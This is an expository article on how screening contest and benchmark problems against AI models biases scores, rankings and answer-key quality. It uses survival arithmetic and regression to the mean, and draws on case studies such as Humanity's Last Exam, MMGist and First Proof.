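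A model with many attempts still has to choose which answer to submit. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI's o1-ioi had a Codeforces rating of 1807 without special selection. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and a fuller method that grouped and ranked the programs raised it to 2214. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), better selection among a model's own attempts produced gains of about 10 to 13 percentage points on Codeforces problems.

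Effort settings can matter most when the grading is strict. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) describes a coding task on which Claude Opus 4.7 got full marks at the first try in 5 of 18 runs at high effort and 16 of 18 at the next higher setting. The average score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42. A contest that gives no credit for a nearly correct program would turn that small improvement into a large one. But more effort doesn't always help. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that more effort raised accuracy smoothly on reasoning benchmarks, including competition mathematics, but unevenly on agentic coding tasks, where accuracy dipped at some settings.

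The largest differences come from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tasks, checks its work and sends it back to try again. *PutnamBench* consists of problems from an American undergraduate competition, rewritten so that a computer can check the proofs. On its first 50 problems, the scaffold in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) raised the number solved from 1 to 47 for Kimi K3 and from 3 to 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An organizer who tested only the bare models would have concluded that almost all of these problems were safe from AI. These results are provisional, and the setting favors scaffolding because the proof checker catches every error.

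### MathArena and the 2025 IMO

Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues tested models on the 2025 IMO using best-of-32, in which the model writes 32 proofs for a problem, then judges them two at a time in a knockout tournament. Human graders see only the winner. Balunovic and colleagues repeated this procedure four times per problem. GPT-5 scored highest of the six models, with 38%, or 16 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal.

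The test was generous compared with a single attempt. One of the judges looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection. Epoch AI pointed out that the procedure uses between ten and a hundred times as much computing as one attempt, so the results don't show how the models perform by default.

These scores don't show the models' limit either. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, solved five of the six problems with GPT-5, and also with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored 32% under best-of-32. Their pipeline has the model write a proof, improve it, look for errors and correct them, and it accepts a proof only after five clean checks. This helps partly because Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens at a time and nearly always used them up on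 the first draft, while each later step gave it another 32,768.

Huang and Yang worked on problems that were already public, and ran the pipeline an unspecified number of times. MathArena later ran a cleaner comparison, testing the pipeline on a university competition held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the pipeline, moving it from 92nd place to 3rd among 434 human participants. So best-of-32 poorly estimated what the same model could do with a better method, even though it used far more computing than most organizers would.

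### What to demand before believing that AI cannot solve a problem

1. The exact model version, and how the tester got access to it. "o1" was not specific enough in January 2025, when people in one thread couldn't tell whether their accounts had the same model.

2. The date of each run. This shows whether solutions were already public, and how old the claim is. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used 53 second-division Codeforces problems from September 2024 to February 2025, the period that includes Round 1000, and the best models did so well that their ratings risked becoming outliers. Some of that may be contamination, but a failure from that period says little about current models.

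3. The effort setting and the actual thinking time. If the tester can't choose a setting, the time is the best substitute, and an answer in ten seconds to a problem that takes others seven minutes should prompt a check of the version.

4. The tools. Ask whether the model could run code and search the web. Code execution belongs in a test of what a cheater could do. In a retest after the contest, web search should be off.

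5. The full prompt and scaffolding. Small changes in the setup can make scores incomparable. Vals AI, which tests models on IOI problems, put its results on a separate board after it replaced a setup that had given models an interactive grading tool.

6. The number of attempts on each problem, successes included. Ask whether each was a new conversation, what feedback the model got, and when the tester decided to stop. One failure is very weak evidence, and eleven corrections in one conversation are not eleven independent failures.

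7. Full transcripts and the submitted solutions. They let an outsider see whether the model was nowhere near an answer or one step away, and whether it looked anything up.

If the organizer can't supply these, the claim should be limited to what the record supports. For problem E of Round 1000, "o1 can't solve it" becomes "one tester recorded one failed attempt with o1 before the contest."

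## How to work out what screening does to a score

One failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Organizers who screen a pool of problems keep the ones they saw the model fail, so they choose the test's problems on this weak evidence. Simple arithmetic shows how far screening lowers a score and how much of the drop disappears when someone runs the model again.

### The chance that an item survives

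Suppose that a model solves an item with probability *p* each time it tries, and that the tries are independent, so one result has no bearing on the next. The model fails a single try with probability 1 − *p*. An item survives *k* tries only if the model fails all of them, which has probability

(1 − *p*)^*k*.

Before Codeforces Round 1000, the tester recorded eleven failures by o1 on problem B. If those tries were independent, the formula implies that o1 would fail all eleven about once in 2,000 cases on a problem it solves half the time, but 31% of the time on a problem it solves a tenth of the time. Problem E had one recorded failure, and o1 would fail a single try 10% of the time even on a problem it solves nine times in ten.

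The formula also works in reverse. For an unbroken run of failures, it gives the largest *p* at which such a run has at least a 5% chance of happening. This limit is 95% after one failure, 63% after three, 24% after eleven and 14% after twenty. DeepSeek-R1 failed 20 times on the easy version of problem F, which is still consistent with a success rate of about one in seven.

For example, a pool of 100 candidate items might contain 40 that the model solves with probability 0.9, 30 with probability 0.5 and 30 with probability 0.1. The model's expected score on the pool is (36 + 15 + 3)/100 = 54%. The organizers run the model on the pool and keep only the items it fails.

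| | Candidates | Left after one failure | Left after three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9 | 40 | 4 | 0.04 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 3.75 |
| *p* = 0.1 | 30 | 27 | 21.9 |
| All items | 100 | 46 | 25.7 |
| Expected score on a fresh run | 54% | 30% | 16% |

After one round of screening, about 46 items remain, and the organizers can truthfully report that the model solved none of them. But if someone runs the same model on them again, it should solve 13.8, or 30%, made up of 3.6 from the easiest group, 7.5 from the middle group and 2.7 from the hardest. After three rounds, about 26 items remain, and the model should solve about 16% of them on a new run.

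The expected score on a fresh run equals the share of the remaining items that one more round of screening would remove. In the example, a second round would remove an average of 13.8 of the 46 items, or 30%.

Each extra round of screening removes fewer items than the one before. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the share of a pool that a model solves at least once in *k* tries as 1 minus the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*. In the example, that share is 54% after one try, 68% after two and 74% after three. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the last items take so long to solve. The chance that a model fails every try at a given item shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but a pool usually contains a few items with a tiny *p*, and after many tries these make up most of the unsolved items. They checked this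 on 128 mathematics problems attempted by Pythia, a family of small open models.

This pattern makes it hard to lower a model's expected score to zero by screening. If the values of *p* in a pool range evenly from 0 to 1, the expected score on a fresh run of the problems the model failed in all *k* screening runs is 1/(*k* + 2). That is 33% after one failure, 20% after three and 8% after ten, though few organizers will run every candidate problem ten times.

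### Why the model does better on a fresh run

The rise from 0% to 30% is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of more ordinary results to follow extreme ones. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* illustrates this with blood pressure. People whose first reading is extreme tend to have a second reading closer to average, because random error contributed to the first. A doctor who treated them between the two readings might credit the treatment for the change. In a screened test, every item was included because the model failed it, and some of those failures were bad luck that won't repeat.

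Screening records can't show how much of the 0% was luck, because the organizers used them to choose the items. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares a similar problem to sorting coins. Someone has a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. They flip every coin ten times and keep any fair coin that landed heads all ten times. Only new flips can distinguish the fair coins they kept from the rigged ones, because both have the same record of ten heads.

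Engstrom and colleagues examined a real case, ImageNet-v2, which is a rebuilt version of a well-known image-recognition test. Its builders tried to match the original test by using a noisy measure of how readily people accepted each image's label. Models scored 11.7 percentage points lower on the new version. After Engstrom's team measured the images again and corrected for the noise, only 3.6 points remained unexplained. The builders made the same mistake of selecting on a noisy measurement and then trusting it, although they weren't screening against a model.

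*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions screened against models, shows the rebound directly. An exact-answer question could advance only if every screening model got it wrong, yet four of those models later scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished set. Phan and colleagues attributed this to randomness in the models' answers and warned that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of the set, probably contributed too, since each could advance even if one screening model got it right.

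The proper baseline for a new model's score is a fresh run of the reference model, not the organizers' zero. A new model with the same *p* as the reference model on every item will score about 30% on the 46 items, and a journalist could mistakenly report a jump from 0% to 30%. If a new model scores 36%, the gain on those items is about 6 points.

Better elicitation can raise the score further. Suppose an outsider's prompt triples the model's odds of success on each item, which raises its chances from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.25. The outsider will then score about 48% on the items that the organizers recorded as 0%. Of those 48 points, 30 are regression to the mean and 18 come from the prompt. To separate the two effects, a tester has to run the model again with both the organizers' setup and the better one.

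In a real contest, chance can easily hide the rebound. If six items have an average *p* of 0.3, the model has roughly a one-in-eight chance of solving none on a fresh run and a one-in-four chance of solving three or more. A second zero on a six-problem round therefore does little to confirm the first. Several fresh runs help distinguish items the model sometimes solves from those it never solves.

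### How screening changes a comparison of models

People mostly use test scores to compare models. Screening can distort that comparison more than it distorts the overall level of scores, because it removes the items that one particular model did well on.

Two other hypothetical models also score 54% on the pool of 100 items. The first has the same *p* as the reference model on a random half of the items and an unrelated *p* on the rest. The second has an unrelated *p* on all of them.

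| | Whole pool | Items left after one failure | Items left after three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, organizers' figure | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Reference model, fresh run | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| Similar model | 54% | 42% | 35% |
| Unrelated model | 54% | 54% | 54% |

Three equally good models now get very different scores. Screening can even reverse a ranking. An unrelated model that solved only 45% of the pool would still solve 45% of the remaining items on average, beating the reference model on a fresh run by 15 points.

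Completely unrelated models are rare. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or basic design, and between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because an event that surprises everyone produces a shared error.

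The calculation needs the rate at which two models fail the same contest problems, and neither study measured it. But both studies make it likely that screening against one company's model also lowers its rivals' scores. Part of this drop is harmless, because some items are hard for everybody, including people. If the remaining items are no harder for people than the rejected ones, the drop reflects weaknesses the models share.

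Screening against a panel of models spreads the penalty out, but each model on the panel still bears some of it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves this. Suppose a rule keeps an item if fewer than four of eight models solve it. One model's result affects whether the item is kept only when exactly three of the other seven solve it. In that case, the item stays if the model fails and is removed if it succeeds, so the model's score either includes a failure or loses a success. When the same answers are used for selection and scoring, taking part can therefore never raise a model's score.

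With a panel of one, this argument gives the organizers' 0%. The penalty shrinks as the panel grows. On one set of programming tasks, Li measured it at 4.07 points for panels of eight and 0.39 for panels of 96. Experiments in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also support the pattern in the table. When questions were filtered using one model at a time, nearly every model fell several places in the ranking on the questions it had been used to filter.

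A reader comparing two models on a screened test should check whether either was the reference model or came from the same family. If one was or did, the comparison is biased against that model. If both differ from the reference model about equally, their ranking is more reliable than their scores.

### Why yearly scores can stay flat

The damage to a trend is easiest to see with a formula that exam designers use to relate a test-taker's ability to an item's difficulty. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, give the simplest version, in which the probability of solving an item is

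*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%. This is the same curve as the Codeforces rating formula in different units, with one unit here worth about 174 rating points.

Suppose organizers adapt a contest to the best current model every year. In the first year, the model's ability is one unit below the items' difficulty, so the gap is −1 and the model scores 27%. The best model's ability and the difficulty of new items then both rise by one unit a year.

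| Year | Ability | Difficulty of that year's items | Score on that year's items | Score on the first year's items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 27% | 73% |

The yearly results show no progress, even though the score on the first year's items, kept as a frozen set, nearly triples. Both measurements are accurate, but only the frozen set holds difficulty constant.

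A yearly score measures only the gap between ability and difficulty. If difficulty rose by 1.5 units a year instead, the score would fall from 27% to 18% and then 12%, even though the model improved at the same pace. If difficulty rose by half a unit, the score would climb to 38% and then 50%, and a forecaster would see half the true rate of improvement. Estimating ability and difficulty separately requires some overlap between tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both for many models and benchmarks at once.

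To see whether screening by itself can raise difficulty this fast, suppose the organizers collect the same kind of 100 candidate items every year and give the model one try at each, while the model's ability rises by one unit a year. The model's score on the kept items is 0% in the screening run every year. But the number of items kept falls from 46 to 33 and then 21, and the model's score on them in a fresh run rises from 30% to 39% and then 54%.

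More tries per item would hold the score down for a while. In the second year, two tries would bring the fresh score back to 29%, though only 20 items would remain. By the third year, the model would solve even the hardest group 45% of the time, so no amount of screening could push the expected score below 45%. To keep the score flat, the organizers would have to write harder candidate items. This fits DNR's prediction that it would become harder to write problems that stump AI.

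The rejected items are therefore informative. The model solved 54 of the 100 candidates in the first year, which is a fair estimate of its score on the pool, and 67 and 79 in the following years. Publishing only those counts would give forecasters a much better trend than the contest results do, provided that the candidates stayed comparable.

### How flawed items accumulate

A model that correctly solves an item with a wrong answer key gets no credit, so screening keeps the item. Screening also removes sound items that the model can solve, so flawed items make up a larger share of those that remain.

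Suppose 3 of 100 candidate problems have wrong answer keys, and the model solves 90% of the 97 sound ones. If screening removes the problems the model solves in one try, about 9.7 sound problems remain, along with all 3 flawed ones (assuming the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key). The flawed share rises from 3% to about 24% (3/12.7).

In general, if a share *f* of the candidates is flawed and the model solves a share *s* of the sound ones, the flawed share after one try is

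*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)).

As reference models improve, screening with them produces a worse test, even if the organizer is equally careful about everything else. With the same 3% of wrong keys, screening with a model that solves half the sound items leaves a test in which 6% of the items are flawed. If the model solves 99% of the sound items, 76% of the remaining items are flawed.

Flawed items put a ceiling on later scores. If 24% of the items have wrong answer keys, a model that answers everything correctly scores 76%, and a forecaster might mistake this for a limit on AI. Zhou and colleagues apply a logistic formula to AI benchmarks, and its longer version allows for such ceilings by giving each item a "feasibility", the highest chance of success that even a very able model can reach. An item with a wrong key has a feasibility close to zero.

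Large benchmarks have enough errors for this to matter. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4% of the public questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, after audits and corrections, though disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. The project logged over 70,000 attempts to stump the models with a question, and about 13,000 questions, or 19%, reached human review. If every faulty question reached review, and later reviews removed faulty and sound questions at the same rate, a fault rate of 3% among the original attempts would have produced about 15% at the end. This calculation is rough because reviewers were looking for faults and some attempts were probably rewrites of earlier ones.

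Ambiguous items accumulate in the same way. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. Skill makes little difference on an ambiguous question, unlike on a hard but sound one. Sung and colleagues measure how well an item separates people from models by taking the gap between skilled humans and skilled models, then reducing it when the best humans differ in how likely they are to succeed. This helps distinguish real anti-AI items from bad ones but requires answers from many people.

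Programming contests and olympiads probably start with wrong answer keys for fewer than 3% of their problems, because organizers prepare several solutions and contestants complain about mistakes. Candidates can't report wrong keys in an exam or hiring test that never shows them the answers.

The flawed items are all among the 13 that survived screening, so a careful person who checks those will find all 3 wrong keys without looking at the other 87. The model's answers can speed this up. If the model gives the same "wrong" answer on every run, or several unrelated models agree on one, the key is the first thing to check.

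### Where the arithmetic fails

The survival formula assumes that tries are independent. Suppose that whether o1 solves an item depends entirely on the wording of the prompt, and half of all reasonable prompts work. If a tester picks one prompt and uses it three times, the item has a 50% chance of surviving, whereas the formula gives 12.5%. If the item survives, a fresh run with the same prompt will score zero again and seem to confirm that the model can't solve it, even though another person's prompt would have a 50% chance of working. Repeated corrections within one conversation aren't independent tries either.

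Rewriting a problem until a model fails can also select a version that the model failed by chance. The Codeforces authors who kept writing problems until o1 failed on one presumably stopped at the first failure. Suppose an author writes five versions of a problem, each of which the model solves nine times in ten, and tests the model once on each. The model has a 41% chance of failing at least one. The author may then publish that version as resistant to AI, even though it is as easy for the model as the others. Readers could notice this only if the log included the abandoned versions.

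Setters also learn which problems models can solve and stop proposing them. Suppose they cut the easiest group in the pool from 40 items to 10 and raise the hardest from 30 to 60. The model now solves 30% of the candidates instead of 54%. One round of screening leaves 70 items, and the model scores 20% on them in a fresh run. The organizers have rejected fewer items than before, so their screening looks milder, but the finished test is harder for the model. The rejection count doesn't reflect this change because the setters made it before anyone ran the model. Comparing the new candidates with older ones that were equally difficult for humans would reveal it.

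The logistic formula requires a stronger assumption, that one number can describe a model's ability and another an item's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues consider this generally reasonable for AI benchmarks. It is less safe for a test whose organizers looked for tasks on which models are unusually weak compared with people, because skill at applying standard algorithms and skill at noticing odd facts about a new problem may improve at different rates.

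A flat score can mean that a model hasn't improved on the kind of problem a contest now uses. Suppose a contest has moved entirely to ad hoc problems of constant difficulty, and a model gets much better at standard algorithms but no better at ad hoc problems. If it scores 27% in the first year, it will score 27% every year after that, and later versions will still score 27% on the first year's items. A forecaster who assumed that rising difficulty explained the flat score would credit the model with progress on ad hoc problems that it hadn't made. The forecaster can test that assumption by running the new model on the old items. Even a sudden rise on those items might mean only that the developer had fixed one weakness, so the forecaster should also check whether the model improved on ordinary problems over the same period.

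## What experiments on screened questions have found

By this arithmetic, screening should lower every model's score, lower the reference model's score most, and raise the share of bad items. The cleanest test of these predictions is a 2021 experiment on models that are now obsolete. The recent evidence covers much stronger models, but it comes from tests that were not designed as experiments.

### One set of questions, 18 reference models

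Phang and colleagues took four existing question sets and screened each one separately with 18 reference models. Two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The reference models ranged from tiny research models to DeBERTa, which was then among the best at such tasks.

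Their screening was more thorough than giving a model one try per item. They briefly trained the reference model on the task and recorded its internal representation of each question. Then they trained many simple classifiers on these representations, each on a random part of the training data, and dropped every item that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few items were left to drop. The models they scored afterwards came from separate training runs, so even the reference model's score came from something close to a fresh run.

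The screened questions were also hard for other models. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI set, but after screening with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores fell less on the two everyday-situation sets, perhaps because they were lower to begin with.

The screened questions did not compare the models fairly, because the ranking depended on which model had done the screening, even when each model's result on the items it had screened itself was excluded. Some of this variation was probably noise. On MNLI and SNLI, strong screening left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, where a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On the other two sets, stronger models still tended to rank higher. But noise can't explain why almost every model fell in the ranking on the items it had screened itself and none rose.

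For MNLI and SNLI, Phang and colleagues also had labels from five human annotators for each item. The stronger the reference model, the less the annotators agreed on the items that remained after screening. Agreement was consistently high on the items removed in the first pass. Low agreement can mean that an item is hard, ambiguous or mislabeled, and the researchers couldn't tell which from this experiment.

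They also examined ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people had written to fool a model. Two of its three rounds targeted a model called RoBERTa-Large. On those rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below guessing, which difficulty alone can't explain, because the writers had found out which wrong answers it tended to give.

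### Separating hard-for-AI items from bad ones

Sung and colleagues designed their measure, AdvScore (2024), to separate items that expose a weakness in models from items that are simply broken. It gives each item the score

*μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*).

Here *μ* is the gap between skilled people and skilled models, *δ* is the disagreement among the best human players, and *κ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If the answer key is wrong, people and models both fail, so *μ* is close to zero and the item scores almost nothing.

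Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four sets of questions written to be hard for AI, using 9,347 human responses and ten models released between 2020 and 2024. Their own set, AdvQA, scored highest, at 0.31, and TrickMe, a set of quiz questions, scored 0.13. The other two had negative scores, which means that models had overtaken people on them. FM2, a set of true-or-false claims, scored −0.07. Bamboogle, whose questions take two steps to answer (for example, naming the capital of the second-largest US state by area), scored −0.21.

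Comparisons between sets are not very reliable because different people answered them. AdvQA's human answers came partly from eight teams of trivia experts, whereas Bamboogle's came from crowdworkers, whose recorded answer to who directed the highest-grossing film is "No idea". The trend within each set is more reliable because the human answers stay fixed and only the models change. TrickMe was the most adversarial set in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. Bamboogle and FM2 had had negative scores since 2022, and AdvQA's score fell the least.

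AdvQA's writers saw live answers from T5 and DistilBERT, two small models that were already weak by 2023 standards, yet their questions were still hard for GPT-4. The writers were trivia experts who produced 399 questions, of which 182 remained after an editor and the players removed the poor ones. This is some evidence that how long a question stays hard depends more on careful writing and human checking than on the strength of the reference model, though one question set can't settle it.

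### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer keys

*Humanity's Last Exam* is the best-known recent test built by screening. *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of "Humanity's Last Exam" Competition* (2026), a Queen Mary University of London news item about two of the question-writers, reports that the organizers screened questions with five of the best models of late 2024. It gives the best scores in early 2025 as about 8%, from OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A year later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38.3%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis later measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The exam has worked as a frozen item set because its questions have stayed nearly the same. Regression to the mean explains only the first few points of the rise. Contamination could explain some more, since most of the questions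 are public.

What the remaining 45 points mean depends on how many of the answer keys are right. Several groups have checked.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE items. Outside experts judged each question, answer and reference solution, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 items passed unchanged. Another 1,143 were corrected after two expert teams independently proposed repairs, and the remaining 689 stayed "uncertain".

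It would be wrong to read this as 1,832 bad questions. Many of the repairs affected only the reference solution, which plays no part in scoring. The effect on scores is a better guide:

| Model | Original test | Corrected test | Repaired items, before | Repaired items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
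| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only text items whose question or answer changed. Dividing the gain on the whole test by the gain on those items implies that they make up about a quarter of the text questions. If so, even a perfect model would score only about 80% on the original exam, and a score of 55% is closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

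The weaker models did much better on the repaired items than on the rest. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them but only 29% on the corrected test as a whole. This would be expected if many were fairly easy questions that passed screening only because their answer keys were wrong. Another possible explanation is that models helped to find the faults and propose the repairs, so some of the new keys may favor the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and their experts made the final decision on every change. An audit in which the experts never saw a model's answer would show how much of the gain is real.

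The flawed items lowered every model's score by roughly 8 to 12 points but barely changed their order, so the original exam was adequate if used only to rank these models.

The exam also made models look overconfident. Phan and colleagues found calibration errors above 70% in early models, meaning that the models' stated confidence far exceeded their accuracy. Correcting the questions and answer keys reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error on the repaired items from 63 to 28, partly because some confident answers originally marked wrong were correct.

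Smaller audits by others also found many errors. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. It also describes a metal fatigue question that depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

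### What is left when every model fails

Organizers who screen against a large panel keep the items that no model on it can solve. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of tests that combine images and text, ran 12 models eight times each on 23,250 items from 18 existing benchmarks. No model was ever marked correct on 695 of the items, which are the ones such a screen would keep. People checked these and found that 27.8%, or about 193, were defective. Some had wrong answer keys, some were ambiguous, and in others the automatic scorer couldn't recognize a correct answer, for instance because the model had rounded differently.

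For comparison, Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of 3.3% of labels wrong across ten major benchmarks. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much. An organizer who screens this hard should expect to discard more than a quarter of the questions that pass the screen.

The other 72% passed the check, so an item that every model fails is still more likely to be difficult than defective. Checking only these items would miss most of the defects. The full review also covered other kinds of suspicious items and removed 1,569 in total, roughly eight times the number of defective items found among the 695. At least one model had therefore matched the faulty key at least once on most of the defective items.

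An item may also be flawed if stronger models do no better on it than weaker ones. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for such items in six benchmarks by running series of small open models on them. They flagged 48–58% of the items in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 4–8% of those in MATH, a set of school competition problems. A flag is a reason to reread an item, but they did not confirm that the flagged items were defective, and the rates for some benchmarks changed a good deal with the models used, so the results do not establish that half of GPQA is broken.

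### "AI-hard" for which AI?

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize is a series of contests for open AI systems, with olympiad-style problems that have whole-number answers. The organizers wanted "AI-hard" problems for the second contest, which ended in 2025, and tested them against the open models of late 2024. Nvidia's winning team solved 34 of 50 problems. The organizers also gave an early version of OpenAI's o3 a different 50 problems from the same contest, and it solved 47.

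The entrants had to use open models on limited hardware, while o3 had no such limits, so the comparison is weak evidence of whose methods were better. It does show that the label was narrow, because the problems were hard for the kind of model the organizers had screened against, but a closed model from the same season could solve nearly all of them. Open models came close about a year later, with gpt-oss-120b's results in the third contest, the one Nitarach entered.

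### First Proof

The second batch of First Proof, from June 2026, used much harder material. Its organizers, a group of mathematicians, collected problems that researchers had recently solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the screening in unusual detail. In late April, the problems' contributors ran them on ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organizers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result. They dropped another at its contributor's request after a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final test.

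About a month later, the organizers tested four systems on those ten. Expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Did the organizers screen against that model? | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | no | 6 | $3,186 |
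| UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | no | 5 | $4,799 |
| OpenAI, one prompt | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | no | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 1 | $1,014 |

Leading models had failed on every problem in April, but in June the systems together solved seven of the ten. The April results were therefore a poor guide to what systems could do in June.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was the one model the organizers couldn't screen against, because OpenAI didn't offer it under terms that guaranteed no record of the problems would be kept. Given a single prompt, it solved half the test. Time was probably not the main reason for this result, since it averaged under 40 minutes per problem. It is a stronger model than the ordinary ChatGPT 5.5. The systems could also fetch published papers during the test, whereas the mathematician Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, an account of contributing a problem, recalls that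 the models made no web queries during the screening.

The table is weak evidence for Phang's result, even though the screened model is at the bottom. The Princeton team reported that timeouts had corrupted part of its run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may just be worse at this kind of mathematics. Nobody reran the screened models under the April conditions to see how much of the original zero was luck.

Gilbert also reports that one contributor found the models could solve his problem once he had phrased it suitably, so a failure on the first wording would have misled the organizers. Gilbert's own problem had given the public models trouble, but OpenAI was announcing combinatorics results so quickly that she expected a model to solve it soon. It ended up in a separate set for the public to try.

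### Do the failures reveal real gaps?

Although adapted items can introduce error, choosing items that are easy for people and hard for models is an efficient way to find gaps in a model's abilities. A model can score 95% on a test that samples ordinary problems while being unable to do something that most people find easy, because few of the items require it. One AdvQA question asked for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. GPT-4 answered "Russia". It had worked out the obscure part, the country, but did not name the president, a real fault that an ordinary geography quiz might never have exposed.

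*LiveCodeBench Pro* is the most detailed attempt to map such gaps in competitive programming. Olympiad medalists labeled 584 contest problems by the kind of thinking they require. Models from early 2025 did well on problems that required a known technique or careful implementation, but much worse on those that required a problem-specific observation or working through many cases. The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a rating of about 2100 overall but only about 1500 on interactive problems, in which a program must query the judge for information. No model solved any problem in the hardest tier.

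*LiveCodeBench Pro* found the models weaker on these types of problem, even though it took its problems from several contests, including olympiads with no known screening. When Codeforces setters moved toward ad hoc problems, they said they were exploiting this weakness. The finding is also evidence against the suspicion that anti-AI sets worked only by selecting problems the models had failed by chance.

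If a failure reflects something that models lack, other models should share it. This holds fairly well for the failures on observation-heavy problems, which followed the same pattern across developers. It also holds fairly well for the visual logic puzzles in *MMGist*, where a model has to find the rule behind a picture. Small open models averaged 14.8% on them, large open models 22.4% and closed models 29.5%, and the best model reached only 40.4%. Raising five of the models from low to high effort improved their average from 27.2% to 31.2%. Wrong answer keys are an unlikely explanation, because the audit had already removed the defective items it found. But it doesn't report how people do on the same puzzles, so the low scores could reflect a gap between models and people or puzzles that are hard for both.

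First Proof does have a human yardstick, because the authors described how much work their problems took:

| Problem | What it took, or would take, people | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, geometry | two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, operator algebras | two or three weeks for a strong graduate student (estimate) | 0 of 4 |
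| 5, probability | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | four to five months | 2 of 3 |

The effort a problem took people hardly matched how the AI systems did on it. Two systems produced flawless proofs of a result that had taken two mathematicians months of serious effort, and all of them failed on one that a good student might finish in three weeks. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, who doubts that the unsolved problems were necessarily harder and thinks they were further from anything in the literature. Johannes Schmitt, of the ETH team, told Castelvecchi that on some of these problems the systems were missing one unexpected idea, while on others they had the right approach but couldn't carry out the details.

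That looks like a real and rather specific weakness. All four systems failed, but three of them used the same main model, so the evidence is closer to two independent results than four.

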